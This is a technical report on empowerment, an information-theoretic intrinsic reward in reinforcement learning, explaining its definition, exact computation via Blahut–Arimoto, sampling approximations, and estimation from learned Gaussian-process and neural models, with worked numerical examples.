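# Empowerment as an intrinsic reward computed from an agent's learned model

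## What empowerment is and how it differs from curiosity

Empowerment measures, in bits of information, how much control an agent has over what it will perceive later. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot or a character in a simulated world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Researchers later used it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn behaviour from numerical rewards. There it serves as an intrinsic reward, which an agent computes from its own experience or its own model of the world without being given a task.

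### What a key is worth before there is a goal

An agent with no assigned task is locked in a room, where it can reach any of eight places within its next few moves. With a key to the door, it could also reach eight places in the corridor outside. Most people would say the agent is better off with the key, even if no one can yet name a purpose for it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) make the same point in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject: most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Empowerment quantifies this preference. Eight distinguishable outcomes amount to three bits of choice and sixteen amount to four, so the key adds one bit.

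A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the agent stands and whether it holds a key. An action is a move available to the agent, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Agents in reinforcement learning usually maximise a discounted sum of rewards over time, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ, a little below one, so that near rewards count for more than distant ones.

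The other terms come from information theory. Entropy, written H, is the uncertainty about a variable. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a choice among eight equally likely places has three. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. A channel is any process, such as a noisy telephone line, that turns an input into an output with certain probabilities. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input.

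### The definition

Klyubin and his co-authors treated the world itself as a channel. The agent's action is the signal sent, and what the agent senses afterwards is the signal received. Write s for the current state, A for the action and S′ for the state that follows:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

The probabilities that lead from action to outcome stay fixed during the maximisation, as *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) spells out, and only p(a) varies. That distribution over actions is the source distribution. The quantity inside the maximum splits in two:

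I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first term is large when many different things can happen next. The second term, which is subtracted, is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) interprets the two terms together as a reward for diverse futures that are each predictable from the action. In a deterministic world the second term is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, which is why counting places was enough in the example of the key.

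With noise, counting no longer works. Suppose that the agent stands at the door and can either turn the key or wait. A good lock gives it one bit. If the lock jams half the time, the best source distribution turns the key two times in five. The outcomes then have 0.72 bits of variety, the lock's own randomness accounts for 0.40 of them, and 0.32 bits of control are left. (For larger problems the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum by iteration.)

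Empowerment uses the maximum mutual information over all probability distributions of actions, rather than the value when all actions are equally likely. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains that the simpler measure is misleading when large numbers of actions have the same outcome. For example, if 99 of 100 actions leave a door shut and one opens it, equal probabilities give a mutual information of about 0.08 bits. The maximum, called the capacity, is one bit, because the agent can choose whether the door opens.

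One step is often too short to show what a situation offers. The n-step form replaces the single action with a sequence and looks at the state at the end of it:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₀, …, aₙ₋₁) of I(A₀, …, Aₙ₋₁; Sₙ | s)

The number n is the horizon. If the door is seven steps away and the horizon is five, the key adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. The n-step value can't be computed by adding up single-step values. Belikov gives an example in which the agent makes two binary choices and observes whether they differed only after the second. When the other choice is random, each choice alone carries no information about the outcome, but the two together carry one bit.

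### Plans that react, and plans that do not

In the formula above, the agent commits to the whole action sequence at the start. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes such actions as selected "blindly", and the usual term is open-loop. In a closed-loop version, later actions can depend on what happens along the way. The difference can be large. Suppose a lever controls a bulb, but a coin toss after the agent has made its plan decides which lever position means "on", and a small lamp shows the result. Whichever position the agent committed to in advance, the bulb lights half the time, so open-loop empowerment over the bulb is zero. An agent that checks the lamp first can choose whether to light the bulb, so its closed-loop empowerment is one bit.

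For the same outcome, closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment, because an agent that can react to what it sees can also ignore it. Early work mostly used the open-loop version because it is far easier to compute, and Salge and colleagues expected little difference in most scenarios. Recent work has moved toward the closed loop. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses directed information, which sums, over time steps, the information that the actions so far give about the next state beyond what earlier states already give. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) replace action sequences with skills, which are policies indexed by a code z. The channel runs from z to the state at a random later time. The discount factor γ replaces the horizon by setting how far away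 that time tends to be.

### Having control and exercising it

Potential empowerment is the maximum mutual information achievable from a state, and it measures how much control the agent could exert from there. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular way of acting achieves, so it never exceeds the potential. An agent that holds the key but always walks to the same corner has four bits of potential empowerment and zero bits of effective empowerment. The distinction goes back to Philippe Capdepuy, who called the second quantity "actualized", and Ji and colleagues illustrate it with a hiker. A hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because every trail starts from it, while one who maximises effective empowerment sets off down the trails, taking a different one for each skill.

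In this report, "empowerment" without an adjective means potential empowerment, as it did in 2005. Many methods whose stated aim is empowerment optimise effective empowerment instead.

The source distribution is used to compute empowerment, not to choose the agent's actions. If it gives trying a faulty lock a probability of two in five, that doesn't mean the agent should try the lock that often. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes the maximiser as a device for scoring the state, and Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, confine it to the agent's internal planning. In the world, the agent follows a separate policy that takes E(s) as its reward, and it might pick up the key and then stand in the doorway. In *Efficient Empowerment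 Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020), the source distribution maximises mutual information at one state, while the policy maximises the empowerment that accumulates along a whole path.

### What its inventors claimed for it

The 2005 proposal started from the problem that natural selection alone gives very sparse guidance, since one wrong move can kill an animal and a population is tiny compared with the number of behaviours it might try. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv hypothesised that there is a utility function which organisms of every kind could use with only local knowledge of the world. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, status in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all widen the range of things the organism can do. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. The paper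 summarised the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

It was a large claim on small evidence, which consisted of grid worlds, a maze and some simulated evolution of sensors. Eight years later Salge and colleagues still counted none of the driving hypotheses as settled. They also named a plain limit: if the state that somebody wants the agent to reach offers few options, an empowerment maximiser will not go there. (POWER, a later measure by Turner and co-authors, brings goals in explicitly by averaging the best attainable value over many reward functions.)

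### The screen of random noise

Better-known intrinsic rewards encourage an agent to seek the unfamiliar. In the early formulations of artificial curiosity, the reward is the agent's error in predicting what it will observe (*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, 2026). Novelty rewards favor observations that the agent has rarely had. Both kinds send the agent to where it knows little, which is sensible as long as there is something to learn there.

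If the locked room had a screen showing static, an agent rewarded for prediction error would keep earning high reward by watching it, because it could never learn to predict the next frame. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) separates this kind of randomness, which no amount of data removes, from uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, which more data can remove.

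Random noise can severely impair what a curious agent learns. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a test in a 30-by-30 grid where half the cells produced 200 new random bits at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the model of an agent with Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 1991 curiosity reward had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable half, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a milder case, in which a novelty-rewarded agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy screen as a goal-directed agent. Its success rate fell by about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed agent, so the distraction did little harm to its task performance.

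The static on the screen adds nothing to empowerment. It raises H(S′ | s) a great deal, because the next frame could be anything, but it raises H(S′ | A, s) by exactly the same amount, because knowing the action does not help predict the frame. The difference between the two terms therefore does not change. This follows from the definition and holds for the true quantity, but an estimate from a poor model could still be wrong.

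*CIG* (2026) uses screens that change only when the agent takes a certain action, so the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears. A reward for prediction error can grow without limit as the agent repeats that action, while empowerment gains at most one bit, for the choice between keeping the old picture and replacing it. Now suppose the agent has a remote control that selects any of 1,000 channels, each with its own fixed picture. A curious agent stops earning reward once it has learned the channels, but empowerment rises by almost ten bits and stays there. Belikov regards this as the counterpart of the noisy-TV problem, since an empowerment-driven agent can get stuck on a controllable object with many settings. He doubts that any change to the agent alone would fix it.

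Later curiosity rewards also avoid static, but they do it by rewarding learning progress, the rate at which prediction error falls, which is zero on pure noise. These rewards still depend on what the agent is learning, whereas empowerment depends on what it can do, and Salge and colleagues call the two complementary. An agent that maximises empowerment has no reason to explore further if its empowerment is already high where it is, even if it knows little about its surroundings. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and Meeden, 2021) compared a curious agent with an empowerment-inspired one in four grid worlds where outside rewards were rare, and both seemed to benefit about equally. However, the worlds were small, and the second agent's reward was related to channel capacity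 but not identical to it.

### Why the agent needs a model

An agent can compute prediction error as soon as it has predicted something and seen the result. Computing empowerment takes more information, because it depends on the probabilities of what would follow from every action, including those the agent does not take. In the first grid worlds, the researchers wrote the rules, so they already knew these probabilities. Mohamed and Rezende point out that the probabilities are generally unknown. An agent that computes its own empowerment therefore has to get them from experience, and the direct way is to learn a model that predicts how states follow from actions.

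The model has to capture what actions cause. If an agent always opens the curtains at dawn, its records will contain a strong correlation between opening the curtains and sunrise, and a naive calculation would count the sunrise as an effect of the agent's action. Klyubin and his co-authors avoid this in their 2008 paper by choosing actions at random, independently of everything else, so that any correlation between an action and a later observation must be due to the action's effects.

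The model also has to describe what the agent can perceive. In their 2005 companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues remark that a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but a patient who never perceives the effect will never know of this control. In their grid world with a pushable box, an agent that senses only its own position has an empowerment of 5.93 bits everywhere over a horizon of five steps, as if there were no box. If the agent also senses the box, its empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, although its power over the world is unchanged.

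The designer therefore has to choose which variables count, and that choice can introduce the designer's preferences into a reward that is supposed to be free of tasks. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) faced this choice with Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft. They measured empowerment over the agent's inventory alone, because fine control over health and hunger would have included skills for making the agent's health worse.

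The agent estimates its own empowerment, and Salge and colleagues warn that a poor world model will skew the estimate. An agent that has never seen a key open a lock has a model in which the key changes nothing. It computes three bits of empowerment with or without the key, so it will leave the key on the floor until curiosity or chance teaches it what the key does.

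## Calculating empowerment when the model is small and exact

An agent can compute its empowerment exactly if it has a small, correct table of what every action does in every state. Most of the early results come from worlds small enough for such a table, where a reader can check many of the numbers by hand.

### Counting cells on a grid

Suppose an agent on a square grid can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. The agent senses only its own position, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. Nothing is random, so empowerment is log2 of the number of cells the agent can reach.

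In the open, the agent can reach five cells in one step, including its current one, so its empowerment is log2 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the four moves, leaving three cells and log2 3 = 1.58 bits. With two steps, the agent can reach 13 cells in the open (3.70 bits) and six from the corner (2.58 bits).

In the two-step case, the 25 possible action sequences lead to only 13 cells. Five sequences return the agent to its starting cell: staying twice, or stepping out and back in any of the four directions. Only one, north twice, reaches the cell two places to the north. If all 25 sequences are equally likely, the agent is therefore five times as likely to end in the starting cell as in that northern cell, and the mutual information is 3.54 bits. Entropy is largest when all 13 cells are equally likely, so maximising mutual information means using a source distribution that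 gives each cell a probability of 1/13. The five sequences that return to the start then have a combined probability of 1/13, and the mutual information rises to 3.70 bits.

Klyubin and his co-authors used the same five actions in their first maze, a ten-by-ten grid with internal walls. Salge and colleagues reproduce the result for five steps, with empowerment ranging from 3.46 bits in the most cramped cells, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best connected ones, where it can reach 46.

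### Actions that do not always work

Now suppose the agent has only two actions, left and right, and a fault swaps their effects 10% of the time. By symmetry, the best source distribution picks each action half the time, which gives the outcome one bit of entropy. Once the action is known, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain because the fault might have struck, so empowerment is 0.53 bits, about half the one bit the agent would have without the fault. Empowerment falls to zero if the fault strikes half the time, but it returns to one bit if the fault strikes every time, because a control that is always reversed is as predictable as a normal one.

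The result also depends on what the agent knows before it acts. If a warning light shows whether the fault is about to occur, the agent has one bit of empowerment instead of 0.53. Salge and colleagues state the general rule that knowing more about the starting state can raise average empowerment but never lower it.

Randomness doesn't reduce empowerment if the outcomes of different actions never overlap. If going left leads to a random cell in the west wing and going right to a random cell in the east wing, the agent still has one full bit of empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states that the agent can bring about, and this number need not be whole. For example, the control with the 10% fault gives the agent about 1.44 effective successor states.

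### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When the actions are not symmetrical, the best source distribution is seldom obvious. Suppose that staying always works, while moving north works half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. (The numbers are the same as for the lock that jams half the time.) Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published a method for such cases in 1972. It starts from any source distribution that gives every action some probability, usually equal probabilities, and then repeats two calculations. The first gives each action a score:

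d(a) = sum over s′ of p(s′ | a) · log2 [ p(s′ | a) / p(s′) ]

Here p(s′) is the overall probability of the outcome under the current source distribution. The score is high if the action tends to produce outcomes that would otherwise be rare, so that seeing the outcome reveals a lot about which action the agent chose. The average of the scores, weighted by the current probabilities, is the current mutual information. The second calculation shifts probability toward the actions with high scores:

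new p(a) = p(a) · 2^d(a) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities sum to one. (Published versions often write the exponential function in place of the power of two, which goes with natural logarithms.)

With equal probabilities of staying and moving, the agent ends up in the northern cell a quarter of the time and remains in its cell three quarters of the time. The score for staying is log2(1/0.75) = 0.415. The score for moving is 0.5 · log2(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 · log2(0.5/0.75) = 0.208. Their average is 0.311 bits. The update multiplies the probability of staying by 1.333 and that of moving by 1.155. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the probability of moving is 0.464.

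| Round | Probability of moving | Score for moving | Score for staying | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
| After 1 | 0.464 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 |
| After 2 | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The probability settles at 0.4, where both actions have the same score and the update no longer changes it. Each round removes a little more than a third of the remaining distance. The gain over equal probabilities is only about 0.01 bits in this example.

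Starting probabilities of zero cause trouble because each round multiplies the old probabilities, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero. Salge and colleagues suggest stopping either after a fixed number of rounds or once the estimate changes by less than some threshold. Using the scores to decide is safer, because the true capacity always lies between the current mutual information and the highest score. After one round of the example, it lies between 0.317 and 0.381 bits.

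Empowerment can also be calculated exactly in a slightly larger world, the taxi problem, which is a standard test in reinforcement learning. A taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and delivers them to one of four marked places. It has six actions, and its moves go astray 20% of the time. Counting the passenger's position and destination, there are 500 states. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* computed three-step empowerment for each state, using all 216 possible action sequences. The values ran from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. They were generally high in the centre and low in the corners, but they also rose where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was on board, at the destination, because picking up or dropping off the passenger gives the taxi another way to change the world.

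The algorithm needs a finite list of actions. For continuous actions, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) approximates the world as a linear channel with Gaussian noise, whose capacity is easier to compute. Other methods train a neural network, called a decoder, and use it to compute a lower bound on the capacity.

### Why long horizons are expensive

Open-loop empowerment treats each sequence of actions as a single action. With five actions there are 5ⁿ sequences of length n, which is 3,125 for five steps, almost ten million for ten, and about 30 billion for fifteen. The number of places the agent can reach grows far more slowly. On an open grid it is 2n² + 2n + 1, or 481 cells after fifteen steps, so nearly all the sequences are redundant.

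In a deterministic grid, a program can avoid listing every action sequence by keeping a list of the cells reachable so far and extending it one step at a time. This stops helping when the number of states grows too large, as it does if the agent can rearrange its surroundings. It also fails when transitions are noisy, because each sequence then leads to a distribution over cells. Two sequences that can end in the same cells may do so with different probabilities, so the algorithm needs a separate row for each sequence.

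Exact studies keep the horizon short because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with it. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in an arena of several rooms, where the agent had up to nine actions per cell. It used a horizon of five steps, which let the agent take other rooms into account while keeping the computation feasible. Even at that horizon, a single state can have up to 59,049 action sequences.

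### Sampling some of the sequences

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, needed a much longer horizon of fifteen steps. Their agent lived in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by Minecraft and had twelve actions for moving, digging and building, which makes about 15 quadrillion possible action sequences. They used sparse sampling, which draws 1,000 sequences at random, runs each through the model, counts the different places where the agent ends up and takes the logarithm of that count. The agent made this estimate for the state that would follow each possible action and chose the action with the highest estimate.

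In a deterministic world this estimate can be too low, because the sample may miss states that few sequences lead to, but never too high, because the agent can reach every state the sample finds. If a random sequence ends in state s with probability p(s), then m samples find that state with probability 1 − (1 − p(s))^m, and summing this over all states gives the expected number found.

On the five-step grid, 221 of the 3,125 sequences end where the agent began, but only one leads five cells due north. A random sample of 1,000 sequences has about a 27% chance of including that one. On average, it covers about 55 of the 61 reachable cells, giving 5.79 bits instead of the true 5.93. A sample of 100 covers about 33 cells, giving 5.05 bits.

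The error also differs between states, which matters more to an agent that only needs to find the best state. Salge and colleagues compared several hypothetical worlds, each with ten reachable states. When all ten were equally likely, fewer than 50 samples gave a good estimate. When one state had a probability of 91% and the others 1% each, 100 samples would find only about seven of the ten. The true empowerment is the same in both worlds, but the sampled estimate is higher for the first. In the experiments, the estimates for different actions were often so close that chance could change their order. Early in one test, they were between 55 and 65 reachable places.

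The paper treats both effects as partly useful. Random errors can free an agent from a spot where any one step looks worse than staying. The preference for places that many sequences of moves reach also makes sense if some routes might later become blocked. But it works against a place that only one exact sequence can reach, such as a corridor behind a locked door, even if that place offers the most new options.

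With a fixed number of sampled action sequences, computation time grows only in proportion to the horizon. Accuracy usually falls, because a longer horizon tends to add reachable states that the samples can miss. Impoverished empowerment instead tries all action sequences over a short horizon, keeps the few that contribute most, and repeats the process from the states where those end.

Counting outcomes does not work in noisy worlds, as Salge and colleagues acknowledge. If the agent's sensors included a screen of static, nearly every sampled action sequence would end with a new picture, and each picture would add to the count even though the agent has no control over the static.

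### How the horizon changes the ranking

The choice of horizon can also determine which state has the highest empowerment. An example with the same five actions compares the centre of a closed room of three by three cells with a one-cell-wide doorway in the wall between two large halls.

| Horizon | Centre of the closed room | Doorway between the halls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
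| 2 steps | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| 3 steps | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 19 cells, 4.25 bits |

The world is the same in every row, but the agent prefers the closed room with a horizon of one step, has no preference with two steps, and prefers the doorway by more than one bit with three.

The order can also reverse in a noisy world. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* gives an example with two actions and three states, one of which the agent can never leave. That state has zero empowerment at every horizon. Of the other two, the second has more empowerment at one step (1 bit against 0.77), but the first has more at two steps (1.12 bits against 1). The difference shrinks to about 0.01 bits by five steps.

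That example also shows why using equal probabilities gives a worse approximation of the maximum as the horizon grows. From the second state, a growing share of the possible sequences end in the trap. If all sequences are equally likely, the mutual information falls from 1 bit at one step to about 0.19 bits at five, although the agent can still choose between two distinct outcomes.

Empowerment computed over a short horizon may still reflect the structure of the wider world. In the maze, cells with high five-step empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to all the other cells, including those more than five steps away. This depends on the maze being much the same throughout. In the world with a pushable box, the relationship did not hold when the box was beyond the agent's horizon, and Salge and colleagues knew of no general account of when it holds.

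If the horizon is too long, empowerment no longer differs between states. In the ten-by-ten maze, an agent with 100 steps can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is log2 100 = 6.64 bits wherever it stands. Empowerment is also the same everywhere if the agent's sensors record every action it has taken, because each action sequence then has its own outcome and every state scores the maximum. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do or see everything has no reason to prefer one place to another.

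## Estimating empowerment from a learned model of the dynamics

An agent that lacks a correct table of what its actions do has to learn a model. It acts for a while and records transitions: the state it was in, the action it took and the state that followed. It then fits a forward model that takes a state and an action and returns probabilities for the next state. It uses this model to compute the channel capacity from each state it might visit, and takes the result as its reward. As it acts on this reward, it records new transitions, refits the model and computes the reward again.

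The agent will have tried very few of the action sequences that the calculation covers, so the reward depends mostly on the model's predictions for the rest.

### Gaussian processes and a pendulum

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, by Jung, Polani and Stone, ran the whole loop on a simulated pendulum. The motor at the pivot is too weak to lift the pole directly, so the agent must swing the pole back and forth to gather energy before balancing it upright. The state consists of the pole's angle and speed of rotation, and the agent chooses among five torques.

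The model is a set of ten Gaussian processes, one for each combination of torque and state variable. A Gaussian process fits a smooth function to the data and gives a mean and a variance for each prediction. The variance is small near recorded transitions and increases with distance from them. To predict three steps ahead, the method uses the mean of each prediction as input to the next. Five torques over three steps make 125 sequences, each with its own bell-shaped distribution over final states.

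From there the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm works as it does on a table, except that the sum over outcomes becomes an integral. The program approximates the integral by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing 200 random final states from each sequence's distribution and averaging over them. It compares every sample with all 125 distributions, which takes about three million evaluations for each state it scores.

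In a continuous state space, unlike on a grid, 125 different action sequences nearly always end in 125 slightly different states if there is no noise. Empowerment would then be log2 125 = 6.97 bits almost everywhere. The method therefore adds Gaussian noise to the outcomes, which the paper compares to the limited resolution of a real sensor. With too little noise, every state scores close to the maximum, and with too much, the effects of different actions become indistinguishable. The amount was set by trial and error for each problem, so the number of bits partly reflects that choice.

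The agent also receives a bonus for uncertainty:

adjusted score = E + u · (log2 N − E)

Here E is the empowerment of the state the model predicts after an action, N is the number of sequences, and u rises from 0 to 1 as the model becomes less certain about that step. If E is 3 bits and u is 0.5, the adjusted score is 4.98 bits. When u is 0, the bonus is zero and the agent chooses actions by empowerment alone.

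Each episode lasted 500 steps and began with the pole hanging down. The agent refitted its model every ten steps, reached the upright region after about 250 transitions, and settled into steady behaviour after three episodes. The comparison algorithm, RMAX, is a standard method that also learns a model, but it had an explicit reward for swinging the pole up quickly and balancing it. RMAX needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space, and ended with a somewhat better score on that reward.

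Much of the difference in speed comes from the models. The Gaussian processes generalised from a few transitions, while RMAX used a grid and had to visit almost every cell under every action. RMAX also had to find the goal using a reward that was flat everywhere except close to it. The experiment is good evidence that the loop works, but it can't separate the benefit of empowerment from that of a better model. The paper's harder tests, a bicycle and a two-link gymnast, used the true equations of motion, and the gymnast was also given a balancing action from a conventional controller.

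### Replacing the list of actions with networks

Listing action sequences becomes impractical for a robot with several joints and continuous torques. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, replaced the list with two neural networks. One is the source distribution, written ω, which proposes an action a in each state s. The model predicts the next state s′, and the other network, a decoder written q, guesses the action from the two states. The average of

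log2 q(a | s, s′) − log2 ω(a | s)

never exceeds the mutual information between action and outcome in the model, and it equals it when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right.

The method needs a differentiable model, so that the program can calculate how a small change in the action would change the predicted state. The program can then adjust the source and the decoder together to raise the bound. A separate policy learns in the same way from the total empowerment along predicted paths. When the equations of motion are unknown, a network learns to compress the sensor readings into a latent state (a short list of numbers) and to predict how each action changes that state.

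For the pendulum, Karl and colleagues supplied the true equations, and the policy swung the pole up and balanced it. Their other experiments used a learned model. A ball in a closed box moved toward the centre, but had no preference among positions too far from the walls to reach one within the horizon. A two-legged walker with 24 sensor readings learned to balance, because a fallen walker can move little besides its legs. The usual reward in that simulation encourages forward motion and penalises falling, tilting the head and using too much torque, so empowerment replaced a good deal of hand-tuning for this one skill.

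These policies mostly used one-step empowerment summed along a path. The researchers repeated the ball experiment with ten-step empowerment and the pendulum experiment with five-step empowerment. The ball spent its time in nearly the same places, and the pendulum's empowerment again peaked in the upright position. Summed one-step empowerment and multi-step empowerment differ in general, but in these smooth systems they led the agent to nearly the same states.

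### Dividing power among directions

For one kind of continuous channel, a formula gives the capacity without sampling or a decoder. Suppose that the final state depends linearly on the actions:

S′ = G · A + noise

G is a matrix, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The singular value decomposition rotates the actions and outcomes so that G splits into separate directions, each with its own gain. A gain of 2 means an action of size 1 moves the outcome by 2.

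The power p in a direction is the average squared size of the action along it, and a direction with gain g carries ½ log2(1 + g²p) bits. The total power P must be limited, because an agent with unlimited power could transmit unlimited information. The remaining problem is how to divide P among the directions.

Adding a little power to a direction raises its capacity at a rate proportional to 1 / (1/g² + p). If one direction had a higher rate than another that also had power, moving some power to it would raise the total. At the best division, all the directions in use therefore have the same rate, so that 1/g² + p equals a common level ν:

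p = max(ν − 1/g², 0)

This solution is called water-filling. Each direction is like a section of a tank with its floor at height 1/g², and the power is like water poured in until it runs out. Directions with high gain have low floors, so they fill first.

For example, two directions with gains of 2 and 0.5 have floors at 0.25 and 4. With a total power of 1, the water level is 1.25, which is below the second floor, so the first direction receives all the power. The capacity is ½ log2(1 + 4) = 1.16 bits, whereas splitting the power equally would give only 0.88 bits. With a total power of 10, the water level is above both floors, at ν = (10 + 0.25 + 4)/2 = 7.125. The first direction receives 6.875 of the power and carries 2.42 bits, and the second receives 3.125 and carries 0.42 bits, for a total of 2.83 bits.

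| Total power | Power at gain 2 | Power at gain 0.5 | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.16 |
| 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 6.875 | 3.125 | 2.83 |

The second direction starts to receive power once the total passes 3.75. A weak control can therefore add nothing to an agent's empowerment until the agent's total power is large enough.

### A linear channel in a latent space

Few real systems are linear, so *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* learns a representation in which the formula approximately applies. Its method, Latent-GCE, developed from a workshop paper by Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*.

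One network compresses the observation into a latent state, and another compresses a sequence of actions into a single latent action. A third network takes the current latent state and produces a matrix G, which is multiplied by the latent action to predict the latent state at the end of the sequence. The prediction is linear in the latent action, but G changes from state to state, so the method can describe a system like the pendulum. Training penalises errors in this prediction and in reconstructing the original observations and actions. The program then finds the gains of G, runs the water-filling calculation and passes the result as a reward to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

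The pendulum also shows why gains differ between states. When the paper derives G for three steps from the true equations, the effect of the first torque on the final speed includes the cosine of the angle from upright. Gravity adds to the torque's effect near the top and opposes it near the bottom, so the same torque has a larger effect when the pole is upright.

Latent-GCE and the decoder methods of Mohamed and Rezende and of Karl and colleagues all kept a ball near the centre of its box, but only Latent-GCE consistently balanced the pendulum. This comparison comes from Latent-GCE's developers, and Karl and colleagues had reported success on the pendulum task with their own method. Latent-GCE also swung up and balanced a pendulum using only pairs of 64-by-64-pixel images as observations, and it kept a one-legged hopping robot standing using a horizon of 64 steps. On a cart with a pole,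 it finally performed about as well as an agent rewarded directly for keeping the pole upright, and it learned about as fast as an agent given the more informative of two such rewards.

The paper describes its estimator as unbiased. This can be true for the fitted channel, but the real system may not be Gaussian or linear in any latent space. The comparisons with the pendulum's true empowerment also use normalised maps, so they test whether the high and low regions are in the right places but not whether the number of bits is correct.

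The number of bits is hard to interpret anyway, because the noise has a fixed size in latent space while the network chooses the scale of the latent state. If the encoder doubled all its outputs and the decoding network halved them again, the latent state would contain the same information. But the gains of 2 and 0.5 would become 4 and 1, and at a power of 1 the estimate would rise from 1.16 to 2.04 bits with no change in the world. Fixed noise also hides differences in reliability. If gusts of wind scatter the outcomes in one region without changing the average effect of any action, that region gets the same score as a calm one, although the agent has less control there.

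The printed capacity formula uses the singular value where the standard formula uses its square. Implementing it as printed would give 0.79 bits instead of 1.16 in the example above, and could reverse the empowerment ranking of two states.

### Control that exists only in the model

Empowerment computed from a learned model can be positive even when the agent has no control over the world. Suppose a room has two buttons that do nothing and a light that comes on at random half the time. The agent presses each button twice. With probability 1/8, the light is on both times for one button and off both times for the other, and a model fitted to these frequencies gives the agent one bit of empowerment. The probability that the fitted value is above zero is 5/8.

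An agent that seeks the highest estimate makes this worse. With ten such rooms, there is about a 74% chance that at least one appears to offer a full bit, and the agent will head for that room. Mutual-information estimators also introduce errors, even when the model is right.

Predicting several steps ahead can also inflate the estimate. The Gaussian-process method passes only the mean of each prediction to the next step, so it tends to underestimate the final uncertainty. If three steps each add noise of variance one and the noise accumulates, the true variance is three, but the method gives one. For a direction with gain 2 and power 1, the estimated capacity is then 1.16 bits, while the true capacity is 0.61. Jung and colleagues expected the error to be negligible at horizons of three to five steps, and a simulated pendulum with no real noise is an easy case.

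The model can also make the opposite error and miss control that the agent has. Far from any data, a Gaussian process with the usual settings predicts about the same change whatever the torque, with a wide variance, so the agent seems to have no influence there. A neural network's predictions far from its data could be almost anything, so it may overestimate or underestimate the agent's control.

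An agent that overestimates its control in the room with the dead buttons will go there and press them more often as the loop repeats, and the new records will lower the estimate. Missed control does not correct itself, because the agent stays away, like the one that left the key on the floor, and doesn't collect the records it needs. The uncertainty bonus is meant to get the agent to try what it would otherwise avoid, though it also mixes some curiosity into the reward. Because the bonus covers only the next step, it favors actions with unfamiliar immediate results and gives no extra credit to a familiar place from which unfamiliar options begin a few steps later.

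More data will not correct every overestimate of empowerment. If the model cannot represent gusts of wind, the agent's estimate for a windy region can stay too high however much data it collects there.

### A reward that changes during training

The reward is computed from the model, so it changes whenever the model does. It can rise or fall even when the agent stands still and nothing around it changes. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a fixed reward, and an algorithm that reuses old experience has to recompute the stored rewards.

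This happened in the pendulum experiment with Latent-GCE. The map of empowerment over angles and speeds settled during the first 200,000 steps, and the policy settled at about the millionth. This order is convenient because the policy did most of its learning from a reward function that had almost stopped changing. The order is less certain in a larger world, where new regions keep becoming reachable and the policy determines which of them the model can learn about.

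### What the model leaves in and out

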